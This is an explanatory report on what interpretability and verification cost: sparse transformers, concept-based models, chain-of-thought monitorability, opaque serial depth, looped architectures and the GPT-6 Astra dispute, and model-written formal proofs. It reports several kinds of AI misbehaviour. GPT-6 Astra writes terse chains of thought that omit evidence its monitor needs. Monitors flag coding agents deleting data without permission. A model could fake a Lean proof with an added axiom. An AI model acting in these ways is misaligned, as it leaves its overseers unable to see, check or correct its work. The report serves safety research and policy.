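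### Why the cost varies

Readable models came close to the usual opaque ones on tables, while the restrictions on image networks and chess evaluation reduced performance much more. One explanation is that people had already done the hardest part for the tables by choosing what to measure. A hospital records a patient's blood urea nitrogen because doctors have learned that it matters, so a model only has to work out how much it matters. Nobody has prepared pixels in this way, so a network has to form its own concepts from them. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, add that the columns of a table can be reordered without losing information. Neighbouring pixels and words are related, and networks can exploit that structure.

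Some results don't fit this explanation. On another dataset from the 1990s pneumonia project, which also had meaningful medical columns, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77. An additive model might have closed part of that gap, because it can fit curved relationships. But foundation models also beat additive models by a wide margin on TabArena's tables, where the columns are meaningful too.

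Interactions between inputs may account for much of the difference. Seet and colleagues point out that additive models lose accuracy when the answer depends on many columns at once. The 46 facts about each pneumonia patient form 1,035 pairs but 15,180 groups of three, and the combined effect of three facts does not fit on a flat chart. Chess is an extreme case because the value of a knight can depend on where nearly every other piece stands, even though the position of each piece has a clear meaning.

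Although handwritten digits consist of raw pixels, Melis and colleagues' certified network was nearly as accurate on them as its teacher, at 99.3% compared with 99.5% on MNIST, a standard set of digits. They certified 98.5% of the pictures against changes of up to a tenth of the full brightness range, far more than 2/255 of that range. Digits are simple shapes with strong contrast, so the features that identify them survive such changes.

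Rudin describes another apparent exception. Some image networks recognise a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. They were about as accurate as the opaque networks they came from. But an ordinary network still determines how similar two patches are, so opaque layers supply the concepts before the readable part begins. How much a restriction reduces performance seems to depend more on how much of the work of forming concepts remains to be done and how many inputs interact than on whether the data is a table or a picture.

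All these tests measure single predictions or games with clear rules, and small losses could grow in a system that carries out long tasks. Suppose a single mistake ruins a ten-step task and mistakes are independent. A component that is right 89% of the time at each step then completes 31% of such tasks, and one that is right 79% of the time completes 9%. A system that can find and undo its mistakes would lose less, and readable parts might make the mistakes easier to find, but none of these comparisons measured either effect.

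A general assistant also receives raw text and images, and few of its tasks come with columns prepared by experts. Restricting the whole assistant to readable parts would therefore probably reduce performance far more than restricting a model of pneumonia risk. But once the assistant has put the facts of a loan application into a table, a readable model could make the decision with little loss of accuracy.

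## Language models built to be interpretable

Two teams have measured how training a language model to be easier to understand affects its performance. Researchers at OpenAI removed nearly all the connections inside small models and found that these models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to match ordinary ones. Guide Labs, a company, trained a larger model to express its predictions in terms of labelled concepts and reported only a small drop in performance. The results conflict less than they seem to because the teams made different parts of the model readable.

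### Removing most of the connections

A transformer is hard to interpret partly because it spreads each concept over many neurons (units that combine numbers from the previous layer) and uses each neuron for many concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) discouraged this by leaving each neuron only a few connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

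The models learned to predict Python code. To test whether anyone could understand how they worked, the researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. In one, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text.

For each task, the researchers looked for a circuit, the smallest part of the model that could still do the task:

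1. They gave every node a switch. A node is a single neuron or one of the channels that carry numbers between the model's parts.
2. A node that is switched off keeps a constant value, its average over the training data, so it carries no information about the program in front of the model.
3. A training procedure adjusted the switches to reduce both the errors on the task and the number of nodes left on.
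4. The researchers kept the smallest circuit that reached a fixed target, equivalent to giving the right answer a typical probability of about 86%.

On average, circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers switched off only the circuit, the model did the task badly, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

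The circuit for quotation marks has just 12 nodes and 9 connections. Suppose the program so far ends with `print('hello`. With simplified numbers, the circuit works like this:

1. An early layer computes two numbers for each fragment of the text. The first is 1 for an opening quotation mark of either kind and 0 for anything else. The second is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one.
2. A later part of the model, called an attention head, copies information from earlier fragments to the end of the text. It uses the first number to decide where to look and the second to decide what to copy. Here it finds the opening mark and copies −1.
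3. A negative number raises the score of a single closing mark, and a positive number raises the score of a double one. The model therefore closes the text with a single mark.

Another circuit detects whether a list sits inside another list. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 fragments of text give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both lists. If the inner list grows until there are 40 fragments, the average falls to 0.05 and the model closes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of failure from the circuit and then found it in the complete model. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, so reading the sparse model revealed a weakness that both kinds share.

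The researchers worked out three circuits by hand, taking about a day for each. They chose circuits that looked simple, and those for the other 17 tasks may be harder to explain.

### Why sparse models need so much computing

The estimate of 100 to 1,000 times as much computing applies to both training and using a sparse model. Better methods could reduce it, since many neurons currently stop doing anything useful during training. But according to an appendix, a large gap would probably remain, because AI chips get their speed from moving and multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the units that do this perform about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. If the nonzero weights are scattered, the chip must either use most of its operations to multiply by zero or rely on the part that is about 16 times slower. A chip designed for sparse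 models would need extra space for the wiring that takes each weight to the right place, so it could not match the density of an ordinary chip.

When the researchers made the model larger but held the number of nonzero weights constant, it became both more capable and easier to read. But they have not found a way to keep sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the leading systems.

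### Sorting a prediction into concepts

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a Guide Labs model with about eight billion weights. Guide Labs offers the model through a product called Clarity, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models can be made interpretable with little sacrifice.

To build a list of concepts, the team first used a language model to tag 44 million short passages. Other programs grouped the tags into 33,732 concepts, which cover subjects and aspects of style such as tone. A separate program then marked which concepts appear in each passage of the training text.

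An ordinary language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and a final layer converts this into a score for each possible next word. Steerling-8B splits the hidden state into three parts just before the final layer:

hidden state = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The known concepts are the labelled ones. The unknown concepts are 101,196 further patterns that the model learns without labels during training. The remainder is whatever neither set of concepts covers. The final layer only multiplies and adds, so every word's score splits into the same three parts.

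Suppose the text is "The striker scored a" and the model gives the word "goal" a score of 7.0. The known concept "football" might contribute 3.0, "sports reporting" 1.0, the unknown concepts 2.5 and the remainder 0.5. A user can see that football contributed most and that subtracting its contribution would lower the score to 4.0. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute to any one prediction, which keeps the list of contributions fairly short.

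By Madsen and colleagues' measure, concepts account for about 88% of a typical prediction and the remainder for 12%. The 88% includes unknown, unlabeled concepts, so it overstates how much of the prediction a person can interpret. In the football example, the measure would give 93%, although only 57% of the score comes from labeled concepts.

The team also tried removing the remainder from a smaller model, so that every prediction had to be built entirely from concepts. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending for a passage, fell from about 36% to 31% (guessing would score 25%). They judged this loss too large and kept the remainder. With the remainder, the three parts always add up to the original hidden state, so the split does not limit what the finished model can express. This probably explains much of why the approach reduces performance so little.

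### Whether the cost grows with size

Guide Labs trained models of several sizes with and without the concept module to measure how much it reduces performance. Some were the usual kind of language model, which writes one fragment of text at a time, and others were Steerling-8B's kind, which fills in blocks of hidden fragments in any order. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module reduces performance by a small, fixed amount, even as computing increases a thousandfold.

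The evidence for this is narrower than it sounds, because the controlled runs cover only a 17-fold range of computing without the module and a 31-fold range with it, both less than two orders of magnitude. The "offset" is also a change in the fitted rate of improvement, not a constant gap in performance. For the usual kind of model, the fits imply that a hundredfold increase in computing cuts the prediction error by about 24% without the module and 28% with it. If the fits held at larger scales, models with the module would eventually do better than those without it.

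Madsen and colleagues offer a more plausible explanation. The module makes up about 89% of the smallest model but only 4% of Steerling-8B, so it hurts the smallest models most and makes improvement with scale look faster. The results are therefore good evidence that the performance penalty does not grow quickly over the range tested. They are weaker evidence about Steerling-8B itself, which used about 250 times as much computing as the largest controlled runs. Its prediction error was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 extrapolated from the smaller models.

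Guide Labs compared the full-size Steerling-8B with other developers' models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing. The table gives average scores in per cent, with a different set of tests for each of its two columns. Instruction training teaches a model to follow requests.

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
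| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, Steerling-8B scored about 11% below the average of competing models, close to the 10% that Guide Labs reports, and afterwards it scored 26% below. Neither figure measures the concept module's effect on performance alone, because the competing models also used more computing power and different training data. Most of them date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than the leading models of 2026, so the comparison does not show that the method would work for models that advanced.

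### Two meanings of "interpretable"

Gao and colleagues made the whole path from input to answer readable, down to single weights, but only for simple tasks in small models. Guide Labs made the last step readable in a much larger model, Steerling-8B. People can see that the concept "football" raised the score of "goal", but the model relies on an ordinary opaque transformer to identify football as relevant. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the entire model. Their design resembles the image networks that recognise birds by adding up similarities, where opaque layers also supply the concepts.

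Guide Labs' result therefore does not refute OpenAI's. The concept module adds little expense largely because it leaves most of the model's computation unrestricted. A law that required language models to be "interpretable" could cost developers very little or multiply their computing bills by up to 1,000, depending on what lawmakers meant by the word.

### Do the explanations match what the models do?

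Both approaches face the objection that their explanations may be unfaithful, meaning that they do not describe what the model really does.

The doubt about sparse circuits comes from how the researchers switch nodes off. Suppose a neuron's value is 0 on nine texts out of ten and 10 on the rest, where it reverses the choice of quotation mark. If the researchers freeze it at its average of 1, which may be too small to affect the answer, the circuit still works and they discard the neuron as irrelevant. If they instead gave it values taken at random from real text, the circuit would fail about one time in ten. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass this stricter test, which is part of causal scrubbing. They reply that freezing a node at an unusual value should hurt performance more often than it helps, so their method is unlikely to make circuits look better than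 they are. They also point out that removing a circuit ruins the model's performance on the circuit's task. These replies are reasonable, but they do not rule out a neuron like the one in the example.

A circuit's components may also perform other tasks. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, but the circuit uses only nine of them. An explanation of how components perform one task could therefore miss what they do on other text.

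Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, address this second problem by studying individual weights across all kinds of text in a model's training distribution. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those places and wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as near words like "called" and "shouted". To pass, a rule had to meet two conditions:

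- Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to recover at least 75% of the performance lost by removing it.
- Restoring the weight everywhere else had to recover no more than 25%.

The rule also could not apply to more than half of the text, and it had to keep working on ten new samples. In one of OpenAI's sparse models, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights had a rule that passed reliably. In a sparse model trained on simple stories, 9.6% did, compared with 1.5% in an ordinary model of the same design and 0.4% in another small ordinary model. Sparsity makes individual weights more meaningful, even outside tasks that researchers chose in advance. But most of the sampled weights in OpenAI's model had no reliable rule, and a rule describes only when a weight matters, not everything it does.

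The forum post *Steerling-8B*, written about the first release of the model Steerling-8B, objected that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. OpenAI avoids training on its models' written reasoning because of a similar worry.

The concepts' contributions really are part of each word's score, as Guide Labs can point out. But the remainder makes up any difference, so the three parts would add up to the score even if the labels were arbitrary. Labels can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that carries hidden information about gender. The parts would still add up, but the label would mislead anyone who relied on it.

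A better test is to strengthen a concept artificially and see whether the text changes. When Guide Labs first tried this, late in the model's main training, roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any strength the researchers tried. These were less common concepts. Strengthening a concept also made the writing worse. Further training included four short phases that taught the model to respond to such changes. Afterward, the average score for expressing the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, and the score for writing quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06.

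This is good evidence that strengthening a labelled concept can influence the text. It is weaker evidence that the labels explain ordinary predictions, because Guide Labs trained the model to respond to this kind of intervention.

### Explanations without proof

Neither approach proves that a model will behave safely. A developer who wanted to guarantee that an assistant never helps anyone build a weapon could block any answer that activates Steerling-8B's weapon-related concepts, but the relevant information could still pass through the unknown concepts, the remainder or a concept with a misleading label. The developer could estimate how often this happens only by testing. A sparse circuit would explain more of the calculation, but Gao and colleagues checked their circuits on samples of text, and a guarantee would have to cover every possible request.

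In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that safety guarantees may fail unexpectedly if they rest on incomplete understanding. Sparse models might still make some proofs easier, since proofs about small transformers tended to be shorter when researchers understood more of the network. A natural first step would be to try to prove a narrow property, such as that a model always closes quotations correctly in texts up to a certain length.

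Sparse models may be more useful as tools for studying ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal numbers. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the wrong mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a smaller effect. The researchers suggest training a sparse partner for a leading model only on a narrow but important subject, such as deception, which would take far less computing than explaining everything the model does.

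## Readable reasoning and recurrent architectures in commercial models

The leading commercial models have neither sparse weights nor labelled concepts. Their most readable part is the chain of thought, which is useful for monitoring partly because an ordinary transformer can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to output text. Nobody adopted this limit for safety. In September 2026, a news report said that OpenAI had loosened it in its new model, GPT-6 Astra.

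### Why long reasoning ends up as text

A transformer writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes numbers up through a stack of layers, and each layer works on the results of the layers below. A layer can also use results from earlier tokens, but only those that lower layers computed. Results from the top of the stack can return to the bottom only through the token the model writes, which becomes part of the input for the next one.

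Suppose a puzzle takes 200 steps, each of which needs the result of the step before. If each layer of a 60-layer model can do one step, the model can do at most 60 before it writes a token. To finish the puzzle, it has to write intermediate results into the text at least three times.

A model can shorten some long calculations by doing steps in parallel. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, for example, but only three rounds if the model adds several pairs at once. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, note that other problems, including some kinds of planning, can't be shortened this way if widely believed conjectures hold.

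A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs the same block of layers several times before it writes each token. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice. It is as deep as a 44-layer model but stores about half as many weights in its layers. A looped model can still write out its reasoning, but it can do more computation between tokens.

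In some designs, people can change the number of loops after training. Raschka describes a research model whose users can run a four-layer block 8, 32 or 64 times. Performance on HellaSwag, the test of passage endings, levelled off after about eight loops, while performance on mathematics and programming kept improving with more.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through something people can read. Counting each layer as one step, three invented models compare like this:

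- An ordinary model with 60 layers has a depth of 60.
- If a 20-layer block within the 60 runs three times, the depth is 40 + 3 × 20 = 100.
- If a model makes 50 passes through all 60 layers and feeds its internal numbers back to the start each time, without writing anything readable, the depth is 50 × 60 = 3,000.

An ordinary model that wrote 50 tokens could also do up to 3,000 steps in a row, but its opaque depth would still be 60, because people could read the output of each pass. If a model could store unreadable numbers and return to them in later conversations, its opaque depth would have no fixed limit. Storing notes in plain text would not add to it.

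Layers differ between designs, so depth is measured in successive simple operations, each with at most two inputs. By this count, adding up 4,096 numbers in pairs takes 12 steps. Google's Gemma 3 27B, an ordinary transformer, has a depth of at most 11,662 at its maximum text length, and only 340 of those steps come from the length of the text. This is an upper limit because nobody can check every possible way of arranging the same calculation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a program that calculates such limits from a model's design in seconds, though its results are about 28% higher than those of careful hand calculations.

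### DiffusionGemma and the question of what is readable

Any judgment of how transparent a model is depends on which parts of its computation are counted as readable, and for some models that choice makes a very large difference. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) studied a Google model that starts with a block of random tokens and revises all of them in up to 48 passes. Each pass gives the next one the current tokens, which anyone can read, and a set of numbers for each position that blends the tokens the model rates as likely there.

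If people can't read the blends passed between steps, DiffusionGemma's depth is 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of the ordinary Gemma 4 model it comes from. If they can, its depth is 23,571, only 1.1 times that of the ordinary model. The larger figure assumes the model runs all 48 passes, but it usually stops after 12 to 16.

To find out which figure was fairer, Engels and colleagues kept only the most likely tokens in each blend and removed the information in the rest. The model did as well as before on mathematics, science and programming when they kept eight tokens per position, or only those with a probability above 3%. Most of the tokens above 3% were early guesses at the final text, at that position or close by, whereas many of the tokens kept under the eight-token rule were arbitrary. In separate tests, monitors could learn about as much from DiffusionGemma's text as from Gemma 4's.

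This is good evidence that DiffusionGemma does little important reasoning out of sight. Its route to an answer is still harder to follow than an ordinary model's, because any token can change in any pass and later words can influence earlier ones. Engels and colleagues also warn that a different design, or heavy training on results alone, could make a future model's intermediate numbers much more opaque. A regulator who banned the design because of its depth of 608,016 would have excluded a model about as easy to monitor as its ordinary counterpart, but nobody could have established how easy it was to monitor before Google trained it.

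### Reporting depth before training

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a version of the measure that developers can settle in advance. They work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and want companies to track and report the depth of their models. Under their rules, a model's output counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

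- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
- It consists only of tokens that got their meaning from that training.
- Nobody has altered the model to treat the tokens as a code for something else.

Later reinforcement learning does not change the calculated depth, even if it turns the chain of thought into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this weakness so that a company can calculate the depth from its plans, before it spends anything on training. They also recommend testing monitorability directly. Their rules treat mixtures of tokens as opaque, which would probably include DiffusionGemma's blends despite what Engels and colleagues found.

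By Sheffield and colleagues' count, no open model with a readable chain of thought has a depth above 17,000. They count slightly different operations from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, so the figures differ. Depth has grown slowly in these models, and Sheffield and colleagues estimate that doubling it by looping would equal years of ordinary growth. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets a high figure because of long chains of trivial operations, which they regard as a flaw in their definition.

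A limit on opaque serial depth would restrict the design space, but much less than a ban on opaque components would. Developers could use any number of uninterpretable weights, as long as the model regularly passed its work through readable text.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

No such limit was in force on 1 September 2026, when the technology publication The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. Many safety researchers were alarmed, partly because they feared rivals would follow. According to TNW (2026), people on both sides of the argument had co-written a 2025 paper that called monitoring written reasoning a new and fragile opportunity.

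The Hugging Face incident is a recent example of the value of readable reasoning. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn (2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*) that reading chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what happened.

OpenAI disputed the report. Kahn writes that Pachocki and several colleagues accused the publication of causing undue alarm and said that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki also said that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, points out that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence. Raschka thinks Astra probably loops, but notes that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would fit Pachocki's statement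 about depth equally well.

If GPT-4 had 60 layers, the statement would allow the looped model with a depth of 100 and rule out the one with 3,000. It therefore gives real reassurance about the most extreme designs but much less about moderate ones. Rauno Arike objects that Pachocki did not specify what he was counting, which could be layers, parts of layers or single matrix multiplications. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and Sheffield and colleagues consider it plausible that OpenAI's later models were somewhat shallower. If the model before Astra had 40 layers and Astra had 120, Astra would be within a factor of two of a 60-layer GPT-4 but three times as deep as its predecessor. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's design. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret designs should report depth as a multiple of a published model's, so that outsiders can interpret the number.

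### How monitorable Astra is

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which appeared two days after the report, describes a "substantial decrease" in how much monitors can learn from the model's chain of thought. In the tests, Astra does a task and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, acts as the monitor and answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint in the prompt changed Astra's answer. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent ones it clears, so a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

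| What the monitor could see | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning |
| Actions and final answers only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths of output |

Most of the decline in the first row came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, some almost empty, that left out evidence the monitor needed. When Astra wrote more, most of the gap closed, but a difference remained in two of the test environments. OpenAI says it did not intend the model to write less (Mills, 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*).

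This decline also makes an encouraging result in the system card harder to interpret. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's count could be lower partly because the monitor missed some cases. But at least part of the improvement is probably real, because serious misbehaviour here mostly means actions such as deleting data without permission, and monitors given only the actions did better with Astra than with its predecessor.

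### How much computing looping saves

Running one layer twice takes about as much computation as running two different layers once each. Raschka explains that looping mainly saves the memory needed to store weights. Whether it also saves computation depends on how well a looped model performs compared with an ordinary model that uses the same amount of computation.

Kahn mentions studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing, but does not name them. *SMELT* (2026), from researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere, argues that most earlier comparisons kept only the number of stored weights equal and let the looped model use more computing. Its own experiments kept the computing per token, the total number of weights and the memory used for the text so far equal.

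The researchers used mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative sub-networks and use only a few for each token. One ordinary model had 12 layers, and its looped version ran the middle six twice, for 18 layer passes in total. To offset the extra computation, they made the layers narrower, then added more sub-networks to restore the number of weights. For models with up to 54 billion weights, they estimated that looping reached the same prediction error with 6.8% to 18.0% less training computation.

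*Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a looped model with 20 billion weights beat ordinary models trained with the same amount of computing. *SMELT* cites a study in which looped models did worse than ordinary ones when both used all their weights on every token. Running a block *r* times helped only about as much as having *r*<sup>0.46</sup> different blocks, so four runs were equivalent to about 1.9 blocks.

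If *SMELT*'s range holds for larger models, a developer who refused to loop would need 7% to 22% more computing to train an equally good model. That is a small increase compared with the 100 to 1,000 times more computing that OpenAI's sparse models needed. *SMELT* also found that two loops worked better than three or four. Training efficiency therefore gives developers a reason to increase depth by half or perhaps double it, but not yet to multiply it by 50.

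Raschka describes the full-bandwidth transformer, a design that passes the model's final internal numbers from each token to the next. A 60-layer model writing a 10,000-token answer could then run up to 600,000 layers of computation in sequence. In an experiment with a one-billion-weight model, this design shortened the written reasoning on mathematics problems without lowering accuracy, but the reasoning was no longer shorter after the model learned to follow instructions.

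Looping alone is unlikely to explain why Astra is so capable. According to Raschka, Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of logic puzzles and generalisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Saving less than a fifth of the training compute would not normally produce a jump that large. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and Raschka also attributes the gains mainly to better training methods and data. Measuring how much looping contributed would require comparing Astra with a version that differed only in having no loops, and OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

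### Better training with the same depth

The decline in written reasoning also has more than one possible cause. Pachocki says that better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning. The system card supports this. With written reasoning switched off, Astra could do far more tasks than earlier models, including some that required an immediate numerical answer. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

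*Monitoring Monitorability*, the 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers that introduced the tests in the system card, had already listed reasons to expect that chains of thought would become less informative. The reasons included new architectures and the expectation that larger models would rely less on their chains of thought.

A model's reasoning can become less readable without any change in its design. Asked for 17 × 24, a weak model might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them to get 408. A better-trained model with the same number of layers might do all of this in one pass and write only 408. Its opaque serial depth is the same as the weak model's, but a monitor can't see how it got the answer.

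Raschka finds shorter reasoning less worrying. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, writes about 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, and he doubts that this makes Sol much harder to interpret. Capable models may make fewer mistakes that they have to correct. That probably explains some of the difference, but the concern about Astra remains because the missing text included evidence that monitors needed.

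It is still unclear how much architecture contributed. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in design do not explain why Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. But design could still have affected how much Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant cause. Depth and better training could both have contributed, since a deeper model gives better training more steps to work with. Researchers could separate the two effects by training a looped and an unlooped model on the same data and comparing what each can do without writing out its reasoning, but only a few companies could afford to do this with a leading model.

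If pretraining is a major cause, a limit on depth can preserve only part of what monitors now rely on. In the puzzle with 200 steps, a 60-layer model had to write intermediate results three times. If better training lets each layer do two steps, the model has to write only once, and at four steps per layer it can finish without writing anything. A limit of 60 would still be useful, because a model with a depth of 3,000 could complete far longer tasks without writing anything. But the limit would protect less of the written reasoning as training improved, unless regulators kept lowering it and accepted a growing loss of capability.

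A rule could instead set a minimum for how much monitors must be able to detect. OpenAI has loosely committed not to accept a decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The system card does not specify the limit. Such a rule would cover losses from training as well as from architecture, but a developer could check compliance only after paying to train the model.

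## Learned systems that produce code and proofs for a checker

If a small, fixed program can check a model's finished work, people have to trust only that program and the statement of what it checks, so the model can stay opaque. This strategy works with networks of any size, unlike turning a network into code or verifying the network directly. Its main limitation is that many tasks have no checker.

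### Why the author of a proof does not matter

A proof checker is a small program that confirms each step of a formal proof. Lean, one of the most popular, is a programming language in which people can write both a claim and its proof. Here is the thermostat's requirement that its target of 21 °C is warmer than any room below 20 °C:

```lean
theorem warmer (room : Int) (h : room < 20) : room < 21 :=
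  Int.lt_trans h (by decide)
```

The first line is the claim, for temperatures in whole degrees. It gives the name `h` to the assumption that the room is below 20. The second line is the proof. It uses `Int.lt_trans`, a library theorem that if *a* < *b* and *b* < *c*, then *a* < *c*. The first condition is `h`, and `by decide` proves the second by having Lean calculate that 20 < 21. Lean's core, the kernel, then checks that both conditions fit the theorem and that the result matches the claim.

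Lean would run the same check whoever wrote the second line. If a language model tried to prove in the same way that the room is below 19, it would need 20 < 19, and Lean would reject the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs suits language models unusually well, because if a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

People still have to read the claim, and a file that Lean accepts can mislead them. Lean lets an author assume a statement by declaring it an axiom, so a model could add an axiom that every room is below 19 and then "prove" the claim in one step. It could also redefine a term that the claim uses. Users can check for added axioms by having Lean list the axioms behind a proof. The pseudonymous developer gasstationmanager (2026) describes a safeguard against redefined terms in *Updates*, which is to keep the theorem statements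 in a separate folder and check the proofs against them with two tools, SafeVerify and Comparator.

### From 20 person-years to a few weeks

Until recently, this strategy took too much work for most software because people had to write the proofs. The standard example is seL4, an operating-system core whose C code researchers proved to meet its specification. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the proof's length as 200,000 lines, for 8,700 lines of C. The verification took 20 person-years, or about one working day per person for every two lines of C. The original 2009 proof assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly.

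In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The libraries already had fuzz tests, which call a library with many random inputs and look for crashes. The team turned these tests into formal statements that no input causes a crash. Anthropic's language model Claude then wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, checked them.

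EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude's proofs cover 239 test programs and took a few weeks. They show that each program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so random testing could never try more than a tiny fraction of them.

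The guarantee leaves out a good deal:

- It applies to programs compiled for RISC-V processors, while most desktop computers and servers use x86.
- It assumes a simplified model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory.
- It does not cover programs that run several threads at once, programs that load shared code when they start, or faulty hardware.
- It does not cover other ways of using the same library, such as the second read from a 64-byte stream that runs past the end.
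- It does not show that a library's answers are right.

Others are working on the first of these. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof covering a complete x86 program running on Linux. Like the RISC-V proofs, and unlike the first seL4 proof, it is about the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

Comparing a few weeks with 20 person-years exaggerates the saving, because "never crashes" is a much weaker property than "does everything in the specification". According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the work still uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code follows its published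 standard, which is closer to the seL4 result.

### A proof too long to read

Mathematics is a cleaner test of how far checking can scale, because a theorem can be short and its meaning undisputed even when its proof is very long. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Two months into an intensive review, one reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles about a year to repair.

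Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that in 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days, following a simplified version of Wiles's argument. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. A person reading 200 lines an hour would need more than 32 years of full-time work to read it.

Lean checked every step of the proof, which uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A separate tool confirmed that the theorem matches the statement in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to formalise the same proof, said it had "no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics".

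About 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, comes from early attempts in which the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. This does not weaken the result, because Lean checked those lines in the same way as the others. A safety case that depended on the agents' competence or good intentions would have needed an explanation of what went wrong.

### Errors that a checker cannot catch

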